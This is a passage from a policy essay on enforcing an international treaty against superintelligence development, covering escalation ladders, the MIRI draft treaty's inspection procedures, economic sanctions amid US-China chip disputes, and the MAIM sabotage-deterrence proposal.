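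Kahn described many paths between a minor crisis and all-out war, none of them inevitable, and did not expect crises to climb his ladder one rung at a time. But Morgan argues in *Dancing with the Bear* that the ladder still assumes too much, because both sides would have to see each step, agree on where they stood and control their forces well enough to stop there. In Korea and Vietnam, governments struggled to tell how intensely their opponents meant to fight, or whether a lull was deliberate. They also escalated without intending to. American and South Vietnamese attacks on communist bases in Cambodia and Laos drove the communist forces deeper into both countries and helped destabilise their governments.

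Rivals may also order or divide the rungs differently. Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, published a ladder in 2018 based on Kahn's but with only ten rungs, according to the NATO Defense College. An air strike on the building in western China would be hard to place on either ladder. It would use no nuclear weapons, which suggests a low rung, but it would hit a superpower's homeland, which Kahn placed above the first use of nuclear weapons. Washington might consider the strike limited while Beijing considered it the start of a major war.

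A crisis can skip rungs of the escalation ladder too. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, turned the ladder upside down, with total nuclear war at the bottom, to show that people can fall off it as well as climb down it. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), escalation is especially likely when one side sees a threat to its existence or is losing at the current level of conflict. A government that believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence would meet both conditions, so it might go straight from a protest to an attack.

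Another problem with publishing the rungs is that a cheat can stay just below one. According to a report by RAND, Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have all tested how far they could go without provoking a major war with the United States. Syria did something similar with chemical weapons. In 2012 President Obama called their use a red line, and the following year Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. UN-backed investigators later found that its helicopters had dropped chlorine in 2014 and 2015. Using chlorine as a weapon is also illegal, but it is a common industrial chemical and much less deadly than sarin, and those attacks brought no military response. The United States did not fire missiles at Syria until 2017, after Syria had used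 sarin again.

### The procedure in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets out its own escalating steps. A party with a concern notifies the party it suspects, the Executive Council and the head of the Technical Body. The suspected party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues took this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they think even five may be too long.

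If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for one, the suspected state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The 5,000 chips in western China would fill about 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes in total, so nobody could easily remove them unseen. Hiding the results would be much easier, since a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on a portable drive and could also be sent out of the building over a cable.

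If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, restrict the state's AI work or make it surrender chips. It can also call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's name for sabotage, seizure or military force used to stop forbidden AI development. These are a last resort under the draft, so trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and based on credible evidence, and the acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical.

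But the draft waives the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Almost any attempt to build ASI would be time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most of the cases the rule is meant for.

Because the Council acts only by consensus, the steps also differ in whether an accused founder, the United States or China, could stop them.

| Step | Time limit | Could an accused founder block it? |
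|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 36 hours | It could ignore the deadline |
| Explanation | 5 days | It could give an empty answer |
| Challenge inspection | Access 24 hours after the Council's call, but no deadline for the call | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | None | Yes |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a Council call for sanctions | None | Yes |
| Sanctions by another state | None | No |
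| Security Council resolution | None | Yes, with its UN veto |
| Protective Action by another state | None | No |

Every step is available if the accused is Indonesia or Brazil, but most of the middle steps are not if it is China or the United States. In that case, the accuser can complain and impose its own sanctions, but the only further step it can take alone is a Protective Action. The steps that could establish the facts or remove the chips peacefully all need the accused country's consent.

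The consensus requirement also protects the accuser. The Council reviews each Protective Action and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. But if the United States bombed the building in western China, it could veto any finding against itself. China would then have no ruling to cite, although the draft's instruction not to retaliate against a measured action would still apply.

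An earlier version avoids this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the Executive Council 15 seats. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, and all the treaty's parties elect the other ten, with one vote each. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, so neither superpower could stop one alone. *Article XII* keeps the same Protective Actions, but most Council decisions also need only a majority, so the Council could condemn an American strike over American objections.

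The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting a challenge inspection proceed unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because governments feared a political fight or a search that found nothing. Such a rule is only useful if a government is willing to invoke it. A superpower could still refuse to admit the inspectors. But refusing an inspection that most of the Council had approved would publicly break the treaty, whereas a veto under the MIRI draft would be legal, so other governments would find it easier to justify sanctions after a refusal.

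The United States or China might not sign a treaty with majority voting. A compromise might let states with a veto use it against changes to the treaty's limits but not against inspections of their own territory.

### An undeclared cluster, day by day

Suppose the 5,000 chips in western China start a forbidden training run, at half their rated speed, at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028, and Washington complains at the same moment. This is the best case for the treaty, because no real accuser would complain that quickly. Suppose also that China does not use its veto, and that the chips keep running until the Council orders Beijing to surrender them. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decisions or the inspectors' report, so the dates after 6 March are assumptions, apart from the day allowed for access.

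| Date | Step | Training done, as a multiple of the 10^24 FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Washington complains | 0 |
| 2 March | Beijing acknowledges the complaint | 0.3 |
| 6 March | Beijing says the building is for weather forecasting | 1.1 |
| 9 March | The Council calls an inspection | 1.7 |
| 10 March | Inspectors enter | 1.9 |
| 12 March | Inspectors report | 2.3 |
| 14 March | The Council finds a violation and orders surrender of the chips | 2.8 |

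The run passes the legal limit about eight hours before Beijing's explanation is due. When the procedure ends after 13 days, the run has used nearly as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's training did. This procedure would be too slow if the treaty's only aim were to prevent every run above the limit.

But the drafters set the limit low to leave a margin, so a run can exceed it without achieving a breakout. Nobody knows how much computation ASI would take, so the next table gives the breakout time for three possible amounts. It compares the hidden chips with 100,000 declared chips that a state seizes in an open breakout, with both sets running at half speed.

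| Computation needed | 5,000 hidden chips | 100,000 declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 47 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 months | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 13 years | 8 months |

In all three cases, a 13-day procedure would end before the hidden project finished. It would end too late to stop an open breakout if ASI needed 10^25 FLOP, and would leave only ten days to act if ASI needed 10^26. But the parties wouldn't need an inspection to confirm an open breakout, so they could skip most of the procedure.

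Suppose China vetoes the inspection on 9 March, and Washington tries sanctions for 90 days before considering anything harsher. That period ends on 7 June, 98 days after the complaint. By then the hidden project has finished if it needed 10^25 FLOP, but still has about a year to go if it needed 10^26. The veto does the most damage when the breakout time is between two weeks and a few months.

Late detection could waste even more time. If the project had been running for six months before Washington noticed, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP long before then and would be nine months from 10^26. Detecting the project earlier, or setting a deadline for the Council, could save far more time than shortening Beijing's deadline for an explanation from five days to two.

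The procedure would also have to get faster over time. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed threefold a year, a project that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about two years, and its breakout time with the same chips will fall from 15 months to 47 days. At the sixfold rate, the same drop would take about 15 months. A treaty could tie its deadlines to a current estimate of breakout time, so that inspectors would not have to renegotiate them.

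### A pause while the facts are in dispute

A temporary shutdown would be a useful addition near the bottom of the ladder. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body can pause a declared training run if it sees worrying abilities, but nothing requires a suspected site to stop during a dispute. If the accused had to switch the site off within 36 hours of a complaint, the run in western China would stop at a third of the legal limit instead of nearly three times the limit.

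A false accusation that led to a pause would do little harm. If computing time sold for $2.50 per chip-hour, switching off 5,000 chips for 13 days would cost their owner about $4 million. A pause would also reveal fewer secrets than an inspection. Daley warns that inspectors who check one training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its military. A government that wouldn't let foreigners into a military data centre might still agree to turn it off. Outsiders could probably confirm the shutdown with thermal images, because a cluster that size gives off several megawatts of heat.

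A rival could abuse this rule by complaining about every important data centre in turn. The treaty would need to limit the number of pauses, and perhaps require the accuser to pay compensation if inspectors found nothing. A government determined to cheat could refuse, but the refusal would still be informative, because an innocent state would have much less to lose by agreeing.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a looser treaty that also includes pauses. Developers could exceed a computation threshold under strict oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Pausing would be a routine safety measure rather than a punishment, so a government could comply without admitting guilt. But the network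 would need the power to overrule a member institute, since one that answered to the accused government might never order the pause.

Other recent work focuses on producing evidence before a dispute begins. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors and other outsiders can verify. With regular audits, a complaint could start from records instead of satellite photographs, which could save days in the first steps of a response. A treaty would still need to specify what happens when a state fails or refuses an audit.

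### Should penalties be fixed or graduated?

A fixed penalty is the same for every violation. It is simple to announce, and the cheat can't bargain it down, but violations vary in size. Suppose a small violation would gain a state 1 and a large one 10, the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and exposure removes the gain. By the break-even formula, a fixed penalty of 5 would deter the small violation but not the large one. A fixed penalty of 11 would deter both, but a small violation caused by a company's carelessness would then bring a penalty eleven times the gain. A fixed penalty also gives a state that has decided to cheat no reason to keep the violation small.

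A penalty of 2 for the small violation and 11 for the large one would deter both without ruining anyone over a minor breach. This is the main argument for matching the penalty to the violation, and most recent proposals do so in some form. Daley uses the example of a treaty that requires states to declare large training runs, and suggests consequences such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Closer inspection suits a late declaration, and suspending market access suits a run that a government deliberately hid.

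Penalties can also increase the longer a state keeps cheating. This gives the accused repeated chances to stop, but also gives a cheat time to finish its project. In the scenario above, a penalty due on day 90 could not stop a project that needed 47 days. The prospect of that penalty might still deter a government from starting, unless it expected ASI to protect it from anything its rivals did later.

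The American bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 is the standard warning against gradual pressure. President Johnson intensified the bombing in steps, partly to avoid bringing China into the war. North Vietnam used the time to disperse its fuel, build up its air defences and bring in Soviet and Chinese aid, and it kept fighting. Heavier bombing at the start might not have worked either, because the North cared far more about the outcome than the United States did. Still, the case shows that an opponent can adapt to each step before the next.

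Gradual pressure also works only if the target understands it. RAND researchers studied three crises between nuclear powers: Cuba in 1962, the Chinese–Soviet border conflict of 1969 and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. CFISS's *Managing Escalation* summarises their finding that the United States would have limited control over how rivals read its pressure, and that rivals may draw the wrong conclusion from unrelated or unauthorised acts. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If it tightened controls during a treaty dispute, Beijing might think Washington was escalating when one department was only finishing a rule it had planned for months.

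Kahn thought Americans were too reluctant to use moderate force for limited aims and too ready to use extravagant force once committed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). If he was right, the United States would benefit most from having many moderate steps available but would also be the least inclined to use them. Agreeing on those steps in advance might help, because officials would then need a reason not to act.

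The best arrangement is probably a short series of escalating steps in which a dispute can start at any step. An unexplained shortage of 20 chips would first lead to a question. A hidden cluster of 5,000 would first lead to a pause and an inspection, and an open breakout would lead straight to the strongest measures short of force. The severity of the response would depend on the size of the violation and the time left, rather than on how many warnings the accuser had already sent.

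### Should the threats be explicit?

Most arms-control treaties don't mention the use of force. Scher and colleagues spell it out because their treaty relies on deterrence, and they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. Writing it down also let them add limits, such as requiring credible evidence and banning the use of a violation as a pretext for seizing territory. A treaty that didn't mention force would not prevent it, and would not give the accused state these protections.

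However, a government may feel bound to carry out an explicit threat. A vague threat is easier to abandon, and it gives a cheat no exact line to stay below.

Russia's threats over Ukraine are the best recent test of whether vague threats deter. After invading in 2022, Russia hinted at severe consequences if the West armed Ukraine, but did not make clear what would trigger them. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) concludes that this uncertainty had not deterred Washington from expanding its military aid, though it had limited the kinds of aid and slowed their delivery. Under an AI treaty, delaying cheating would help, because a slower covert project is more likely to be caught before it finishes. But a treaty that only slowed cheating would eventually fail.

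The same article points out that leaders sometimes don't know what they want until they have to act. An American president who promised in 2027 to bomb any hidden cluster of more than 5,000 chips might find in 2028 that the risk of war was too great. Governments can predict their milder responses more reliably. They could therefore state exactly what counts as a violation, how long the accused has to answer, and which inspections and economic penalties follow, while leaving open whether and when they would use force.

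The MIRI draft lists the kinds of force a state may use, but it doesn't match particular violations to particular sanctions or set a deadline for the Council. A Chinese official reading it would know that the United States might bomb a data centre, but not what would happen to China's trade the day after a failed inspection.

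## Can economic penalties deter a great power?

The MIRI draft lists trade restrictions among the first responses to cheating, but it lets the state imposing them choose which ones to use. Trade restrictions look much safer than bombing the building in western China, because they kill nobody directly and a government can lift them by signing an order. But they take time to cause economic harm, and a tariff on Chinese goods would not stop 5,000 chips that are already running.

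### What each country can cut off

AI chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out. China's strongest leverage is rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The times in this table are rough judgements.

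| Supply | Who can cut it off | When a cut-off would hurt | Time to replace the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing abroad | United States, through conditions on chip sales | Days | Months, through other providers or smuggled chips |
| New AI chips | United States and Taiwan | Months | Years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States | Months, once stocks run out | Years |
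| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan and United States | Years, since installed machines keep working | Many years for the most advanced |
| Rare earths and magnets | China | Weeks to months | Years |
| Access to consumers | Both | Months | Partial, as exporters find other routes |

A chip cut-off stops the target's stock from growing but doesn't reduce it. If China's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, a complete cut-off would leave it with 16 per cent fewer chips than planned after three months and half as many after a year. The real effect would be smaller. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, points out that China already has a large stockpile, smuggles in chips and rents computing power abroad.

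Replacing American chips would still be slow. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, predicted that it would not match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027, more than three years after Nvidia released it. Volume is the bigger obstacle. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American firms would produce at least fifty times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2026, after adjusting for performance. China may be closing part of the gap in chipmaking machinery. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* cites an unnamed specialist who described seeing a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine, a type that China has had to buy abroad, though one machine is a long way from mass production.

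Governments also need time to prepare a cut-off. President Biden's staff spent two years on the 2022 chip controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and needed allies to go along with them. Those allies lose business. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) notes that nearly 30 per cent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would also cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. Beijing can read such estimates too, which makes the threat of a cut-off less credible.

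### What have sanctions achieved?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, contains the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. The 1990 edition judged sanctions successful in 40 of 115 cases, about a third, and the larger 2007 edition found almost the same rate. Sanctions worked about half the time when the goal was a modest change of policy, but only about a fifth of the time when the goal was to stop a military adventure.

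They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how much the sender got of what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success even if an army had also helped. Robert Pape objected to this in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five of the 40 successes, which lowers the success rate to about 4 per cent. He attributed 18 of the others to force or the threat of it, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded. Elliott replied that sanctions usually work alongside other kinds of pressure and that nobody should expect them to work alone.

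Elliott's standard seems fairer for most purposes, but Pape's may be the better guide to a dispute between nuclear powers. If sanctions on weak states often worked because military force backed them, they should work less well on China or the United States, which no country can safely threaten with force.

Both counts concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed, so, like the record of treaty violations, they leave out many cases in which a threat was enough. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that targets concede more often to threatened sanctions than to sanctions already in force. A government that is going to give way has every reason to do so before the losses begin. An AI treaty would rely mostly on the threat of sanctions, so the usual success rates probably understate how well economic penalties could protect it.

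Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging. It argues that rivals concede less to sanctions than friends do, because a government that expects more disputes fears that any concession will weaken it in the next one. Russia fits this pattern. It invaded Ukraine in February 2022 despite Western threats of severe sanctions. Western governments then froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russian output fell by little more than 1 per cent that year and grew by more than 3 per cent the next, and the war continued. China's economy is roughly nine times as large as Russia's, and many more countries depend on trade with it.

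China Focus cites three conditions that the political scientist William Norris sets for successful economic pressure. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. American pressure on China failed the third condition badly, because Beijing understood it as a demand to accept American dominance of advanced technology indefinitely. A treaty could require much less, such as closing one undeclared building. Chinese leaders could survive that concession, unless they believed the building was about to give them superintelligence.

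### Chips against rare earths, 2025–2026

The United States and China used economic weapons against each other in 2025. By mid-April American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent. On 4 April China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. On 12 May the two sides agreed to cut their tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent.

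A second round began on 29 September, when Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. On 9 October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened another 100 per cent tariff. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, China suspended its October controls for a year and the United States suspended the blacklist extension. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the deal favoured China because every day of paused enforcement gave it time to get round the chip controls, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US China tech freeze* (2025).

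The truce then began to protect China from penalties for other things. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of 2025 Washington was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. Under a treaty, an American president who discovered the building in western China would likewise have to decide whether closing it was worth another shortage of magnets.

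Washington even loosened its chip controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for the US government getting a quarter of the revenue, apparently without getting anything from Beijing. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its side of the truce to 10 January 2027. It kept a 10 per cent tariff on American goods and suspended a further 24 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). It also extended its pause on rare-earth export curbs, as Fitzgerald reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Within a week, the US Commerce Department set new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS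 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to such companies. The threshold for some of this access, reported in EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

China threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

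Each country showed that it could hurt the other within weeks, though neither got the other to change its basic policy. Deterrence is now harder because each side can answer a penalty with one of its own. But the two governments also learned to suspend penalties for fixed periods and to renew the suspensions. A treaty could build on that practice, since a country that cheats has more reason to comply if it has seen penalties end.

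### Could a threat to throttle China's AI produce a treaty?

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, want to use economic pressure earlier, to get China to sign. In 2025 they proposed that the United States and China jointly back a single AI laboratory. After several leading AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, they proposed to "trade throttling for pacing" in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026). The obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to restrict its access to foreign chips and computing. Their first premise is that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

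The argument needs both a fair deal and a threat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing values an unrestricted race at 50, a mutual deal at 40 and a deal that keeps it permanently in second place at 20. It would reject both deals and race instead. If throttling lowered the value of racing to 30, Beijing would accept the mutual deal but still reject permanent second place.

The argument then depends on whether the United States can throttle China that much. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from December 2026, estimates the ratio of American computing to the computing available to Chinese firms under loose and strict controls. In 2027, the ratio would be 6 under loose controls and 12 under strict ones. By 2030, the effect would depend on how quickly Chinese factories expanded. If they expanded slowly, the ratio would be 5 under loose controls and 17 under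 strict ones. If they expanded quickly, it would be 3 and 5. Assuming the same American total in each case, strict controls would leave China with about 70 per cent less computing than loose ones if its factories expanded slowly, and 40 per cent less if they expanded quickly. The threat is therefore strong, but it may weaken within a few years.

Beijing must also believe that Washington would impose economic penalties if China refused and lift them if China agreed. Recent American policy gives it reason to doubt both. Washington sells exemptions for a share of the revenue, so it does not look ready to forgo the sales, and Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep it on a muddled middle path. Agreeing may not bring relief either. In March 2026, Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain because it refused to let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran,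 as Bauerle Danzman recounts. A country has less reason to comply with an AI treaty if complying doesn't protect it from trade penalties over something else. In the break-even formula, this raises f, the chance that a compliant state gets punished anyway.

Critics object to the bargain from both sides. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept separate from the economic contest, partly because Chinese state media already suspect the talks are a way to contain China. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, would reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Thorbecke's worry seems more serious here. Throttling would weaken China relative to the United States every year until it signed, and a government in that position may decide that waiting is too risky.

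### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan reached that decision in 1941. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile followed. Roosevelt seems to have intended to keep licensing some oil, but his officials never released the money to pay for it, so the freeze became a complete embargo. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' supply in storage. It attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, nineteen weeks after the freeze.

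The embargo's severity was part of the trouble, because a navy burns oil every day and each week of negotiation left Japan less able to fight. Japanese planners also expected the American shipbuilding programme to cut their fleet's relative size from about 70 per cent of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where well over 100,000 Japanese soldiers had already died, and the Japanese army's leaders would not accept that. Japan could also seize another source of oil, in the Dutch East Indies. Scott Sagan argues in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that Japan's leaders went to war because they thought the alternatives were even worse, not in a fit of madness.

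A chip embargo would create less urgency than an oil embargo. Data centres don't use up chips the way ships burn oil, so China could run its existing chips for years. Invading Taiwan for its chip factories, as Japan invaded the East Indies for oil, would be a poor way to obtain chips, because the factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers, and the fighting might wreck them. An invasion could, however, deny those chips to the United States.

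The shift in power is the closer parallel. An American lead that grows from 6 to 12 times in a year might alarm Beijing as much as the shipbuilding programme alarmed Tokyo. This is a reason to treat export controls in an open race differently from those under a treaty. In a race, the United States advances while China stands still. Under a working treaty, the limits on training would also bind the United States, so a penalised China would lose money and convenience but would not keep falling further behind. The accuser would do well to say publicly that it will keep to the limits for as long as the penalty lasts.

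Japan's case also suggests keeping the demand narrow. A government can surrender 5,000 specified chips and admit inspectors within a week. Demanding that it abandon its AI industry would be much closer to what Washington asked of Japan.

### States that never sign

A treaty led by the United States and China would also have to deal with countries that stayed out. They would have broken no promise, but one of them could build ASI, rent computing power to a cheat, or hire researchers who wanted to escape the rules. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about these risks, and also that companies in signatory countries would lobby their governments to leave the treaty if foreign competitors could ignore the rules.

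The proposal would start with rewards. A country that joined could use the coalition's monitored computing for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Trade sanctions and visa bans could follow. Members could not fund, host or teach forbidden research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest.

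These penalties should work better on most outsiders than on a superpower. A country without its own chip industry can't replace a lost supply and can do little to retaliate, and joining would give it something it could not easily build itself. Norris's first two conditions therefore hold for such a country. The third also holds if its government wants AI mainly for hospitals and offices, since it would give up little by signing.

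The team also expects outsiders' chips to wear out. They will, but that may not help much. A country that lost a tenth of its remaining chips each year and could not replace them would still have 59 per cent after five years. If training methods improved threefold a year in that time and the country could copy them, those chips could do about 140 times as much useful work as the original stock did at the start. The team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a state with little computing many years of research. That would be true only if the coalition kept its discoveries secret and slowed its own research. Countries that already have large numbers of chips therefore matter most, and the team wants them in the coalition from the beginning.

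### Which penalties suit hidden compute?

In the earlier example, Chinese leaders value a secret project at $100 billion. Sanctions don't remove the hidden chips, so China would keep its gain unless it gave way. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty Chinese leaders expect if caught has to exceed $500 billion, or about 2.5 per cent of China's annual output. The United States and its allies could plausibly do that much damage by cutting off trade. If Beijing saw only an even chance that they would, the damage would have to exceed $1 trillion. If Beijing thought ASI was worth a full year of Chinese output, the penalty would have to exceed five years of output, which is more than any trade cut-off could take away.

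Speed is a harder problem. Suppose the sanctions do $500 billion of damage a year and begin on the first day of the project, the earliest anyone could hope for. They would do $64 billion of damage to the cheat by the end of a 47-day project, and $625 billion by the end of a 15-month one. Real sanctions would start later. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department delayed for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers, although Bessent and others wanted it to act. The department acted only on 23 November 2026, after the delay had become a public scandal.

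The best first penalty is probably to suspend rented computing and new chip deliveries. Officials can revoke an export licence "with the stroke of a pen", as Phillips-Robins puts it, and can restore it as quickly. The loss would fall on the AI industry rather than on farmers and shoppers. It would also be large compared with the offence, since the licences reported in May 2026 covered up to 750,000 chips, 150 times as many as the building in western China holds. A government would risk losing that supply only if it expected the hidden chips to do something the licensed ones could not do under inspection.

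The United States can threaten to cut off China's chip supply only if it keeps selling chips to China, so supporters of a total chip ban would have to give up part of the ban to gain this deterrent. China would also have to keep buying, but ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* records that in September 2025 China's internet regulator was telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. Threatening the penalty is more useful than imposing it, because each use would give China another reason to build its own supply.

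Tariffs and rare-earth controls work better as a second step. They can do far more damage, and China has few AI chips to withhold, so it would need something like them if the United States cheated. But they hurt bystanders and invite retaliation. A total embargo is the strongest economic penalty and the most likely to lead to war, as in 1941, particularly if it cut off fuel or food while the target's reserves were running down.

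These penalties could make cheating not worth the risk if the covert project needs a year or more, inspectors are fairly likely to find it, and Beijing believes that the allies will act together. They would come too late to matter if the project needs only a few more weeks.

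## Would threats of sabotage or strikes deter cheating or provoke a war?

Sabotage or bombing could stop the 5,000 chips in western China within hours, which no sanction can do, but both are much more likely than sanctions to start a war. The best-known case for threatening them is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their proposal doesn't need a treaty. They expected great powers to threaten each other's AI projects anyway, and wanted to make those threats orderly enough to keep the peace.

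### How MAIM is meant to work

If only the United States had ASI and could control it, the United States might develop weapons that China could not resist, perhaps including a way to disable China's nuclear forces. If the United States lost control of the ASI, China would be in danger too. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, as would the United States if China were ahead. Frontier AI projects are also currently easy to disrupt because they depend on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security.

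*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would attack before a rival could finish its AI project, which makes MAIM mainly deterrence by denial.

The steps begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run in a way that looks like an ordinary fault. The attacker then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical strikes on the data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to show the rival how seriously the attacker takes the matter while there is still time to stop.

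Several measures are meant to keep deterrence by sabotage stable. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections to tell a data centre that serves consumer chatbots from one building artificial superintelligence. They would also avoid fortifying their data centres, since a frightened rival that could not stop a project with mild sabotage would have only harsher options. This would require each country to leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack by the other.

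In a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney roughly estimates the odds that MAIM would work, taking China as the country making the threats. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had ASI. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States presses on, which is about two such confrontations for every three successes, though some would stop short of war.

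### Could either side see what the other was doing?

Rivals can count chips and buildings much more easily than they can observe ideas. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took much less money and infrastructure to develop than its American competitors. It surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could arrive faster than spies can report it. Spies who watch a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival will try hard to keep them out.

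Poor visibility can cause two opposite mistakes. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was building ASI, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. AI Frontiers adds that each side may expect the other to attack by mistake. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack its data centres has a reason to attack first.

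Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to build ASI and would exist without MAIM. That is true, but defenders of MAIM also have to show that open threats reduce the dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one.

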